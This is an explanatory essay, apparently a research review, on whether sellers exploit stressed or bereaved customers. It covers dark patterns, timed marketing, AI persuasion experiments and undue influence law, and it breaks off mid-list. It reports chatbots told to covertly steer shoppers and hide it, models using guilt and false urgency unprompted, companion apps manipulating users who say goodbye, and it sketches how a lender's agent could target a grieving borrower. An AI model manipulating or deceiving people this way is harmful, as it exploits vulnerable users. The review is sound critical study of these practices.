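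A sad person who spends more isn't always making a mistake. Scott Rick and colleagues found in 2014 that choosing things to buy reduced people's lingering sadness, apparently because it gave them back some sense of control.

Researchers who study acute stress usually induce it by having volunteers give a speech to a stern panel or hold a hand in ice water. Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand combined 32 data sets of this kind, with 1,829 participants, in a 2016 meta-analysis. Stressed people took more risks and made somewhat worse choices, but the average difference was only 0.17 standard deviations. The difference was 0.26 in tasks where taking risks was a losing strategy and practically zero in the others.

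The research on poverty has held up less well. In 2013 Anandi Mani and colleagues asked shoppers in a New Jersey mall to think about a car repair costing either $150 or $1,500, and then gave them reasoning tests. The expensive repair lowered the scores of poorer shoppers but not of richer ones. The team compared the loss to about 13 IQ points. They also tested 464 sugar-cane farmers in India, who scored worse before the harvest, when they were short of money, than after it. Jelte Wicherts and Annemarie Zand Scholten then reanalysed the mall data without dividing people into rich and poor, and the main result no longer held. In 2021 Michael O'Donnell and colleagues repeated 20 studies on the psychology of scarcity. Some findings replicated well and others clearly failed to.

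In one of the best tests in this field, published in 2016, Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang randomly assigned low-income Americans to take an online survey shortly before or shortly after payday. People surveyed before payday were more eager to get money immediately, but no more impatient about when to do a tedious task. They also did just as well on tests of thinking, took the same risks and made decisions of the same quality. The obvious explanation is that they were short of cash but their judgement was sound. A lender who wrote to them the day before payday would find more willing borrowers because they needed the money.

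Payday is a small and predictable change, though. Supreet Kaur and colleagues studied a larger one among poor factory workers in India who were paid by the piece. They paid a randomly chosen group a large part of their wages early, and most of these workers used the money to pay off debts and buy essentials. The group's output then rose by about 7%, and they made fewer careless mistakes. Losing a husband's wages is probably more like the months before a harvest than the days before payday, so this study and the one with the farmers are more relevant to Maria.

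Tiredness also matters for a message that arrives at 1 a.m. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories and found little support for the long-held belief that self-control runs down with use, so that someone who has resisted temptation all day gives in at night. The effect was only 0.04 standard deviations. There is more support for an effect of lost sleep. In a 2011 experiment, Vinod Venkatraman and colleagues kept 29 people awake overnight and then offered them gambles. They paid more attention to increasing their winnings and less to limiting their losses. That is worrying if it carries over to people reading loan terms, but the sample was small and the participants had been up all night, whereas Maria may only have gone to bed late.

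### Whether marketing works better on people under stress

In 2024 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, reviewed the evidence on website design and vulnerable customers for the charity Citizens Advice. The team expects people who are very emotional or preoccupied with money worries to be more inclined to choose whatever is easiest and most immediate. It expects a grieving shopper, for example, to be less likely to look at a second page of options. But it found very little research that tested such predictions. For eight of the 20 design practices it covered, including revealing fees late in a purchase, it found no study of whether they harm vulnerable people more than others.

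According to survey figures from Citizens Advice, 46% of people with mental health problems had accidentally signed up for a subscription, compared with 26% of consumers in general. This might be because the sign-up designs work better on them or because they see more subscription offers.

Most of the experiments concern "dark patterns", which are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. The European Commission paid for the largest study, whose researchers found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps in the EU. *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment* (Lupiáñez-Villanueva, Boluda and colleagues, 2022) reports the results, and *The transaction test* (Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's online experiment in full.

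In the experiment, the researchers asked 7,430 people in six countries how much it was worth to them for an entertainment service not to sell their data. Each person then chose between two packages that were the same except that the cheaper one let the service sell their data. The discount was always €2.50 less than the person had said data protection was worth, so someone who had valued it at €4 would save only €1.50 by giving it up. Taking the cheaper package therefore contradicted the person's stated preference, and the researchers paid people ten times as much for a consistent choice as for an inconsistent one.

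Some participants saw a plain page, while others saw one of three dark patterns that promoted the cheaper package. The first hid the information about data behind three dots. The second added an emotional message that began "Don't waste time looking for what to watch". The third combined that message with a picture chosen to suit the person's gender and whether they were an introvert or an extrovert.

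The researchers also varied how much time people took. They paid half the participants to explain their choice in writing, to imitate the careful "average consumer" described in EU law. The other half, who stood for vulnerable consumers, lost money for every second they spent deciding. The careful group took 144 seconds on average and the hurried group 24.

| Page | Inconsistent choices, careful group | Inconsistent choices, hurried group |
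|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark pattern | 47.3% | 50.9% |
| Dark pattern, then a request to confirm | 46.6% | 48.6% |

Hurry alone increased inconsistent choices by almost 8 points. But the dark patterns added about 9 points in the careful group and less than 6 in the hurried one. If people under pressure were easier to manipulate, one would expect the larger increase in the hurried group. Bogliacino and colleagues suspect that hurry and dark patterns affect the same people. An emotional message can't change the result for someone who has already made the wrong choice because of hurry.

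If so, a seller who ranks people by uplift would prefer the careful customers. But this assumes that the customer's state is fixed before the seller makes contact. A seller who chooses the moment can combine the effects of hurry and design, which together raised inconsistent choices from 37.8% to 50.9%. Maria's lender can choose whether she reads the offer at noon or at 1 a.m.

The experiment is still a weak guide to her case, because thirty seconds of time pressure is not much like three weeks of mourning. It also had no group that chose at its own pace, so part of the gap between the careful and hurried groups may come from the extra care people took when they had to explain themselves.

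Matching the picture to the person's personality had no added effect distinguishable from chance. Asking people to confirm their choice didn't help much, even when the request told them that the company had used their data to prepare the offer. This suggests that a line of disclosure may not protect customers, although people in this study read it only after they had chosen.

In *Testing for Manipulation*, an earlier version of the work, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues also report that dark patterns had more effect on patient people than on impatient ones, and no clear effect on those who trusted others least. If that is right, sadness could make Maria more impatient without making her easier to trick. The researchers warn that they had too few participants to be confident about such differences.

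They then ran a laboratory experiment that separates selling from manipulating. This time they assigned each participant a value for data protection, so they knew which package was better for that person. A page with emotive wording and a coloured button raised the share of bad choices by 18 points when it promoted the worse package, while a nearly identical page lowered it by 15 points when it promoted the better one. A company that recorded only how many people followed the prompt would have counted both pages as successes.

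Two other experiments looked at which kinds of people give in to dark patterns, and their results conflict. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (draft 2019, published 2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz told almost 2,000 Americans that they had been enrolled in an identity theft protection plan that was free for six months and then charged a monthly fee. When people could simply accept or decline, 11.3% accepted. With mild dark patterns, such as a button marked "recommended" and no immediate way to refuse, 25.8% accepted. With aggressive ones, which included several screens of warnings that people had to sit through, 41.9% accepted, or 37% if people who quit the survey are counted as refusing. Tripling the monthly price made no difference. Less educated people were more likely to give in to the mild version, which did not make people angrier than the plain offer did.

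Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, offered 2,252 people in the UK a made-up investment product. They tested directly whether dark patterns work better on some people than on others, using the equation

Y = μ + αD + ηX + β(D × X) + ε

Y is whether the person accepted, D is whether they saw a dark pattern, and X is a characteristic such as income. β measures how much the effect of the dark pattern changes with X. It was indistinguishable from zero for income and education. Older people were slightly more susceptible to some of the designs, and financial knowledge gave no clear protection.

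The results may differ because the Americans would not pay anything for six months, while the British participants reached a payment page straight after accepting, and many of them stopped there. Zac and colleagues conclude that dark patterns are most dangerous when a purchase takes a single click. A lender that already has Maria's bank details can let her borrow with one click.

Income, education and age change slowly or not at all, so these experiments provide little evidence about the effects of life events. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that well-educated people were less susceptible to mild dark patterns, and a well-educated woman would fall in that group even if her husband had died the week before. None of the experiments recorded recent losses, so they can't show whether bereavement makes a person more susceptible. Researchers would have to compare bereaved people with similar people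 who had not lost anyone.

A few studies deal with temporary states of mind. Pittman (2026), in *Why Friday afternoon is the worst time to shop online*, describes three experiments in which half the participants scrolled through Instagram for 30 seconds before seeing an advertisement for an eco-friendly product. People who had not scrolled preferred advertisements that gave the facts and let them decide. Those who had scrolled preferred advertisements that declared the product the best, because the bold claim made the brand seem more credible. The article gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. Pittman also advises against buying anything at 4 p.m. on a Friday, but the experiments tested the effect of scrolling, not the time of the week. If the finding extends to loans, which Pittman says is unclear, a tired reader would be easier to persuade with a confident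 claim than with reasons.

*Taking advantage of a vulnerable group?* (2013) analysed food advertisements aimed at parents of small children and interviewed parents about them. The advertisements appealed to guilt more often than earlier research had found for other audiences, and parents often spoke badly of themselves when they saw the advertisements. This is good evidence that advertisers use guilt on people new to a difficult job and that it hurts them. The study did not measure whether the parents bought more.

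Research on bereaved customers mostly concerns funerals. In 1995, James Gentry and colleagues interviewed grieving people and concluded that grief leaves them vulnerable when they deal with businesses. In 2018, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority reported that the price of the essential parts of a funeral had risen by more than two thirds in ten years, almost three times the rate of inflation. It found that distressed relatives rarely compared funeral directors. But families also have to arrange a funeral within days, and most have little experience of buying one. They might well overpay even if they were calm, so it's impossible to tell from the high prices how much of the problem is due to grief.

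Other findings suggest that a bad mood doesn't help advertisers much. Lu (2019), in *The Effects of Consumers’ Affect on Attention and Reaction to Ads*, compared tweets about the advertisements shown during two Super Bowls, inferring each viewer's mood from their team's performance. Viewers in a bad mood paid more attention to positive and emotional advertisements, and viewers in a good mood to exciting ones. Mood had no significant effect on what they thought of the advertisements. A disappointed football fan is much less unhappy than a widow, though, and Lu studied tweets, not purchases.

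### Whether sellers gain by choosing stressful moments

No published field experiment appears to have directly tested whether people under stress are easier to sell to. A direct test would involve contacting people at random times before and after a bereavement, dismissal or other serious setback, then comparing both sales and how the customers fared. Existing evidence covers parts of the question.

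Gambling companies know the moment a customer loses, so they can time their offers to follow a loss. In 2021 The New York Times reported that a company's file on a British man who had become addicted to gambling marked him as a customer to "win back" after he had stopped. The file shows what the company wanted, but not whether such offers work. Alex Russell and colleagues asked about 200 Australian bettors to record the messages they received and the bets they placed. People bet more when they had received messages, but bookmakers also send more messages before big matches, when people would bet more anyway.

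In a randomised trial published in 2025, Philip Newall and colleagues asked some Australian bettors to opt out of direct marketing. Those who opted out bet less often, spent less and reported less harm than those who kept receiving it. The trial shows that the marketing increases betting and harms some of the people who respond to it. But it tested all the messages together, so it doesn't show whether an offer is more effective straight after a loss.

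The best field experiment on loans varied the wording of the offer, not its date. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues worked with a South African lender that wrote to about 53,000 former customers, and they randomly changed the interest rate and the look of the letter. A few of the changes, such as showing one example of a loan instead of several, or adding a photograph of an attractive woman, increased borrowing about as much as cutting the interest rate by a quarter. Details that give no reason to borrow can therefore lead people to take out loans. The published results do not show whether customers under stress reacted more strongly than the rest.

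Bertrand and Adair Morse later showed customers of American payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans to cover people until payday, how the fees add up over several months. Customers who saw the total in dollars borrowed about 11% less over the next four months. So part of the demand for these loans depended on people not seeing the cost clearly. But most of the borrowing continued, which fits the finding by Carvalho and his co-authors that people waiting for payday are often simply short of money.

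Experiments have timed advertisements by meals, weather and crowds. Yoon, Li and Choi (2022), in *In search of time to bring the message on social media*, worked with a local restaurant and found that advertisements sent between meals raised spending in the restaurant more than those sent at mealtimes, so the best moment came before people had decided where to eat. Advertisements for home delivery worked better when there was less sunshine. Low mood might explain that, but so might a reluctance to go out in bad weather.

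In 2017, Chenxi Li and colleagues reported the opposite effect of weather on purchases. They studied promotions sent to the mobile phones of millions of people in Chinese cities and found that people bought more, and sooner, when it was sunny than when it was cloudy, and bought less when it rained. If sunshine improves people's mood, as the researchers believed, a seller offering only a discount would do better to contact people when they are happy.

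Michelle Andrews and colleagues came closest to testing offers made at an unpleasant moment. They sent an offer to almost 15,000 people on a Chinese subway, and 2.1% bought in nearly empty trains, compared with 4.3% in packed ones. Packed trains are stressful, but the researchers thought passengers bought more because they were escaping the crowd by concentrating on their phones. A system that learned from these sales would send offers on packed trains whichever explanation was correct.

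These studies show that timing can make a large difference to sales, but they don't show that distress is the reason. The results on weather suggest that good moods are sometimes more profitable. Several of the studies also come from sellers that agreed to publish, which sellers are more likely to do when the results are flattering. *A Systematic Review of User Experiments on the Effects of Dark Patterns* (Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty, 2026) calls the evidence on the real-world effects of manipulative design "diffuse".

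### Why sellers' own experiments stay private

Companies could answer many of these questions far more easily than universities. Luguri and Strahilevitz point out that a company like Amazon can show different designs to different customers and count what they buy, and that many of those customers have already stored a credit card. The two researchers had to invent a product, pretend to enrol people in it and then tell them the truth before anyone paid. The Behavioural Insights Team says that private companies hold much of the knowledge from online experiments.

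Sellers have good reasons to keep such findings private. If a lender found that recently bereaved customers were twice as likely to borrow at night, the finding would be valuable to competitors, and a regulator or a customer's lawyer could use it as evidence that the lender knew what it was doing. Publishing can also provoke a backlash, even when the effect is tiny. In 2014 researchers at Facebook and Cornell University reported that they had changed how many cheerful or gloomy posts 689,003 people saw, and that the users' own posts became very slightly more cheerful or gloomy. The researchers had not asked the users for consent, which caused a public outcry and led the journal to publish a statement of concern.

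Academics are willing to publish research on whether stress makes people easier to sell to, but they can't easily run the experiment. An ethics committee is unlikely to approve selling costly loans to recently widowed people at 1 a.m. to measure how many regret it. Researchers could test a harmless product instead, but people who buy a cheap water bottle carelessly under stress may still be careful about taking on a year of debt.

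The most promising source of evidence is data that sellers already hold. Agents that keep experimenting with sending times, like those Jeunen and colleagues describe, routinely contact similar people at different hours. If a lender's agent does this and records the probability it assigned to each hour, analysts could compare the effect of a night-time message on recently bereaved customers with its effect on everyone else. They could also check who later missed repayments or complained.

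## Whether AI systems sell better when they know the customer

A lender's AI agent might outsell a plain written offer because it argues well for whatever its owner wants to sell, or because it knows something about Maria. Researchers can separate these explanations by testing the same agent with and without personal data. If P(goal, data) is the share of people who buy from an agent that has both a sales goal and personal data about them, then

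P(goal, data) − P(no goal, no data) = [P(goal, no data) − P(no goal, no data)] + [P(goal, data) − P(goal, no data)]

Experiments so far have found that giving an AI agent a sales goal has a large effect, while giving it customer data has mostly small or uncertain effects.

### How far a chatbot can steer a purchase

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the clearest test of a sales goal in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to browse a catalogue of about 5,500 Kindle titles and pick one to receive. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some people used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

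| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

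Each person named the books they thought were promoted, and their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Telling the chatbot to promote those books more than doubled it, and the five models did about equally well. The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but the tactics most closely associated with success were attaching caveats to the other books or giving them a short, flat description. The chatbots rarely invented claims outright. These are only associations, because the models picked their tactics in response to each shopper. Still, a lender's agent could use the same tactics on a credit union's cheaper loan without lying.

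Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot openly tried to persuade said they noticed any bias, though those who did usually named the right books. The warning and labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. The detection score may also understate what people noticed, since someone can see that a book is sponsored and still not think the chatbot is biased. The labelled version ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment.

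After choosing, people could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. So the chatbot changed which book people picked without making them more likely to prefer a book to a dollar. The sponsors gained at the expense of other titles, and the shop may not have sold more books overall. For Maria, being steered from one loan to another would be different from being persuaded to take a loan she would otherwise have done without.

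The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. The researchers call this drop modest, but it is roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their book. The others kept their choice even though they now knew the chatbot had steered it.

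These choices were easy to influence, because most people preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue where the average price was $7.40, so many of them can't have cared much which book they picked. Nobody spent their own money, so the result may not apply to loans. The study also compared the chatbot with a search page, so it doesn't show whether AI sells better than a good human salesperson.

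### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

The shopping experiment counted successful persuasion of every kind. Akbulut and colleagues tried to count manipulation separately. They measured attempts to undermine a person's reasoning by looking for eight cues in replies from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, and false urgency or scarcity.

Nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India covered public policy, finance and health. In the finance task, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, talked to an AI model, and divided the sum again. They could then stake a real bonus of about a dollar on their strategy. One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative cues in pursuit of a hidden goal. Another had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive anyone and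 had no instruction to manipulate. A third group read one-sided arguments on cards instead of talking to the model.

Akbulut and colleagues call the frequency of manipulative cues "propensity" and the change in people's beliefs or behaviour "efficacy". In the conversations about public policy, at least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. A second AI model counted the cues, and the researchers had checked its accuracy only on policy conversations, so they give no rates for finance or health. The lower figure is more relevant to Maria, whose lender told its system to complete loans but not how. If the rate carried over to lending, about one reply in eleven would contain a manipulative cue that nobody had asked for.

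More cues did not reliably mean more influence. On public policy, both versions of the model changed minds more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. In finance, where the model had its largest effects, both versions also led more people to stake their bonus. The instruction to manipulate helped only to strengthen views people already leaned towards. The model did worst on health, where only the version told to manipulate was better than the cards at reversing people's preferences. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and disparaging other people or groups with more. The researchers did not assign these cues at random, so the model may have used guilt more when it was already failing to persuade someone.

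Results also varied by country. Indian participants were more likely than the others to commit money in the health and policy tasks, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often. Sellers need payment more than belief, so tests that measure only opinions may miss part of what matters in a sale.

A company that searched its transcripts for appeals to guilt and false urgency would learn how its agent behaves, but not how much it sways customers. Efficacy figures measure that influence but don't separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion, since they include people to whom the model gave good reasons.

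### The dispute over personal data

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) report the most encouraging results for sellers in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They had ChatGPT and its predecessor write advertisements and political appeals tailored to particular personalities or values. Across seven experiments with 1,788 participants, messages that matched the reader had a significant advantage in 20 of 33 tests. Matching worked fairly consistently for people who were extraverted or open to new experiences, but not at all for especially agreeable people.

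In the last experiment, the researchers knew the personalities of 297 people from earlier surveys. ChatGPT wrote each of them an advertisement for a weekend in Rome, based on their most distinctive trait. People who saw a personalised advertisement first said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one, on a scale up to $2,000. The same method had no significant effect for Nike trainers. In an earlier experiment, each person saw only one advertisement for an iPhone. Those whose advertisement matched their personality rated it as more effective but weren't willing to pay significantly more. Nobody bought anything in any of the experiments.

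In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) set up ten-minute debates in which 900 people each faced either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these details had 81.2% higher odds of moving someone towards its side than a human opponent without them. That figure combines the advantages of using GPT-4 and having the data. The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without it, but this rested on a calculation error. According to *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with a margin of error from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all.

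The largest experiments suggest that personalisation makes AI only slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. In some conversations the model knew the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. Some models were also given extra training on data that included age, gender and party. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an additional 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point.

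Facts had a much larger effect. A model told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Some psychological techniques, such as recasting an argument to fit the person's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o produced more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information. Few people could check that many claims during a chat, especially late at night, even though evidence is supposed to make persuasion respectable.

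These results conflict less than they seem to. After the correction, the debate experiment is compatible with the small effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Matz and colleagues mostly compared messages that suited a reader with messages written for a different sort of person, which makes personalisation look better than a comparison with a good generic message would. Their Rome experiment did compare personalised advertisements with generic ones, but it measured what people said they would pay for a pleasant trip. An advertisement for Rome can feature nightlife for one reader and museums for another. Long-held opinions about taxes may leave less room for this kind of tailoring.

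How much personal data helps probably also depends on the format. An advertiser gets one attempt and can learn what the reader likes only from data collected beforehand. In a conversation, people supply much of this information themselves and the model can respond to it, so data collected beforehand may add little.

The kind of data matters most for timed outreach. These experiments used personality, demographics and political opinions, which change slowly. Maria's lender knows that her husband's wages have stopped and two payments have failed, so it can infer what she needs this week, which it could not do from her age or degree of extraversion. A small average effect in politics is therefore weak evidence about how well outreach based on life events works. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, similarly argues that asking whether personalisation works at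 all is less useful than asking which form works best and by how much.

The average effect can also be small when the effect on a few people is large. Suppose personal data added 8.6 points for one person in twenty and nothing for anyone else. The average would be 0.43 points, the same as Hackenburg and colleagues found. A seller that ranks customers by uplift would look for those people.

Telling people about the personalisation seems to protect them very little. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities, and this did not significantly change the advantage of matching. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes a pilot study in which 565 people saw political advertisements, some with a pop-up warning that the advertisement might target them personally. The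 warning did not significantly reduce persuasion. So a message that honestly explains its timing may still work only because readers ignore the explanation.

### Why tests on advertising platforms mislead

Real advertising campaigns avoid the artificial choices of a laboratory but have a different problem. In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues published field experiments that matched Facebook advertisements to users' personalities. The campaigns reached over 3.5 million people, and matched advertisements produced up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* cites the campaigns as an impressive hint of what knowledge of personality can do.

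Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook's software helped choose who saw each ad. Platforms try to show an ad to the users most likely to respond to it, so two ads in the same test can reach different kinds of people. *The A-B Test Deception* calls this "divergent delivery". Suppose two ads are equally persuasive, but the platform shows one to keen shoppers, 4% of whom buy, and the other to occasional shoppers, 1% of whom buy. The first will look four times as persuasive. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and her co-authors agreed that this can undermine field studies but thought it very unlikely to explain their own pattern of results.

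Maria's lender could make the same mistake with its own records. If its agent chooses who gets a message at 1 a.m. and who gets one at noon, the two groups differ even before they read the messages. The night group might contain more people who were already looking for a loan. The lender could remove this difference by assigning some of the hours at random.

### Reacting to the customer's state during a conversation

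An AI agent can also time an appeal within a conversation. The best-known example involves companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatting briefly with six popular apps and sending each one 200 goodbyes. Five of the apps answered an average of 37.4% of the goodbyes with emotional manipulation, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, others hinted at something the user would miss, and some pretended to hold the user back by force. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never replied manipulatively.

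The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a bot for 15 minutes, then had to say goodbye. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a neutral farewell. When the bot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply. The other tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger helped explain why people wrote more after manipulative replies. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a sample of conversations that continued, three quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave.

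In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and said how they would react. Pleading and pretended force made them much more likely to say they would stop using the app or warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply did not, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. It was also the most effective tactic, so a company that relied on complaints to find bad tactics would probably keep using it.

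This experiment comes closest to testing timing, but everyone received the bot's reply at the same point, straight after saying goodbye. It shows that wording matters at that moment, but not whether the same words would have worked as well five minutes earlier. The participants were also leaving because the researchers told them to. A further experiment found that the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so the tactic doesn't depend on a long relationship.

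If Maria writes that she will think about the loan, she is in effect saying goodbye. The lender's agent could reply that there is one more thing she should know about her application. De Freitas and colleagues measured how long people stayed but not what they bought, and a lender may lose the sale if it keeps someone typing by making them angry. Curiosity looks more useful to a seller because it would keep Maria reading while the agent makes another offer.

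*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether knowing someone's state at that moment makes an agent more persuasive. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets discussed everyday opinions with a chatbot that argued against their views. In half the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew about the measurements, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had them. Across the whole experiment, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

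The effect is striking but hard to interpret, partly because the sample was tiny. When the chatbot had the measurements, it also had instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, which it otherwise lacked. Some or all of the benefit may have come from these instructions, since a chatbot told to pay attention to someone's mood might do better even with random numbers. It also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements, which may have made it sound more certain. After the researchers told participants about the sensing, the advantage in their ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but the shift in their opinions did not clearly shrink. Participants always learned about the sensing halfway through, though, so they may just have grown tired of the chatbot by then.

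### Life events, repeated contact and harm after the sale

None of these experiments recruited people because they had just lost a relative, a job or control of their debts. Akbulut and colleagues leave the exploitation of vulnerable people to future work. To find out whether personal data helps an agent more with bereaved customers than with others, researchers would have to decide at random whether the agent received it. The quantity of interest is

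[P(goal, data) − P(goal, no data)] among bereaved people − [P(goal, data) − P(goal, no data)] among other people

A positive result could mean that the agent exploited bereaved customers, or that it used what it knew to offer them something more suitable. To tell which, the researchers would also need to record what each person bought and on what terms.

Researchers also know little about the effects of repeated contact. Each shopper in the e-book experiment had one session, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most studies in the field use a single simplified encounter, such as rating one message. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, and found that 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained. This fading is a weakness for a political campaign, but a lender needs Maria to agree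 only once, so an effect that wears off in a month could still leave her with a year of repayments. Single conversations can't show whether a customer whom an agent contacts every night would learn to ignore it or eventually give in.

The experiments were also too short, and their stakes too low, to show harm. The e-book shoppers reconsidered their choice within minutes, and participants in the finance task could lose only part of a small bonus. A study of harm from loans would have to follow borrowers until they repaid or defaulted. It would also have to compare fees, missed payments and regrets between borrowers whose agent had information about a recent death and borrowers whose agent did not.

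## Undue influence in contract law and consumer law

If Maria regrets her loan, she could ask a court to undo it, or a regulator could act against the lender for the way it sells. Both might allege "undue influence", but the phrase means different things in contract law and consumer law. A contract claim depends on whether Maria herself consented freely. If a court finds that she did not, it can set the loan agreement aside, and she then repays what she borrowed but no longer owes the agreed interest. Under consumer law, a regulator can act even if no customer has complained, because the test is the seller's practices and their likely effect on consumers.

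### Trust and pressure in English contract law

The leading English case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his business, and later said that he had improperly influenced her. All five judges supported Lord Nicholls's opinion.

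A claimant can prove "actual" undue influence by showing specific acts of improper pressure, such as unlawful threats. For "presumed" undue influence, she doesn't have to prove any such act, because the court infers the abuse from the relationship and the deal. Lord Nicholls gave an example in which a father short of money got his inexperienced children to pledge their share of a family settlement against his mortgage debts, and there was no direct evidence of what he had said to them.

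A court normally draws this inference only if the claimant shows that she trusted the other party with her financial affairs and that the deal "calls for explanation". Lord Nicholls observed that without the second requirement, the law would treat every child's Christmas present to a parent as suspect. If she shows both, the other party has to produce evidence that it did not abuse her trust. Courts presume that doctors have influence over patients and solicitors over clients. They don't presume this of banks and their customers, although a bank can exceptionally acquire such influence.

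Maria would struggle most to show a relationship of trust, because her lender sells loans and has never undertaken to look after her finances. She might also struggle to show that the deal needs explaining, because someone behind on her bills has an obvious reason to borrow. An exceptionally high price would make that easier to show.

Lord Nicholls wrote that undue influence also covers cases where someone has exploited a vulnerable person, and that no single test identifies every case. He confirmed that a claimant doesn't have to show that the deal was bad for her, though he expected few disputes over harmless deals. Under English law, a borrower can therefore challenge the way a lender obtained her consent even if the loan turns out well.

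Independent advice helps the lender but doesn't settle the matter. A solicitor can usually make sure that a client understands a deal, but the client may still be acting under someone else's influence. The House of Lords told banks that when a wife guaranteed her husband's debts, they should get confirmation that a solicitor had explained the risks to her without her husband present. A bank that did so could normally rely on her signature. Maria has nobody to advise her at 1 a.m., and even a clear explanation from the lender's own agent would not be independent.

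Hill (2025) notes in *Undue Influence* that the UK Supreme Court returned to undue influence in June 2025, in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*. The case involved a woman who took on a loan, part of which paid her partner's debts. English judges have said much less about borrowers who accuse the lender itself of exploiting their grief.

### Odorizzi and the hour of the request

American judges have paid closer attention to timing. In June 1964, police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a California elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity, which was then a crime. By his account, he had just been through questioning, booking and release on bail, and had not slept for 40 hours, when the district superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. They said they had his best interests at heart and that there was no time to consult a lawyer. They told him they would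 keep the incident quiet if he resigned at once, but that otherwise the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest. He signed the resignation. A court threw out the charges the following month, but the district refused to take him back.

In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (Fleming, 1966), the California Court of Appeal found no duress, because the school officials had a legal duty to begin dismissal proceedings and so had threatened nothing unlawful. It also found that Odorizzi had not made out fraud or mistake. But it held that the facts could amount to undue influence, which it described as "persuasion which overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". Undue influence requires undue susceptibility in one party and excessive pressure by the other. The susceptibility can be temporary, and it can come from exhaustion or emotional anguish. Situational vulnerability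 like Maria's could therefore satisfy the susceptibility requirement.

To help courts recognise excessive pressure, Justice Fleming listed seven signs that often occur together:

1. The parties discuss the deal at an unusual or inappropriate time.
2. They complete it in an unusual place.
3. The stronger side insists on finishing at once.
4. It puts extreme emphasis on the bad consequences of delay.
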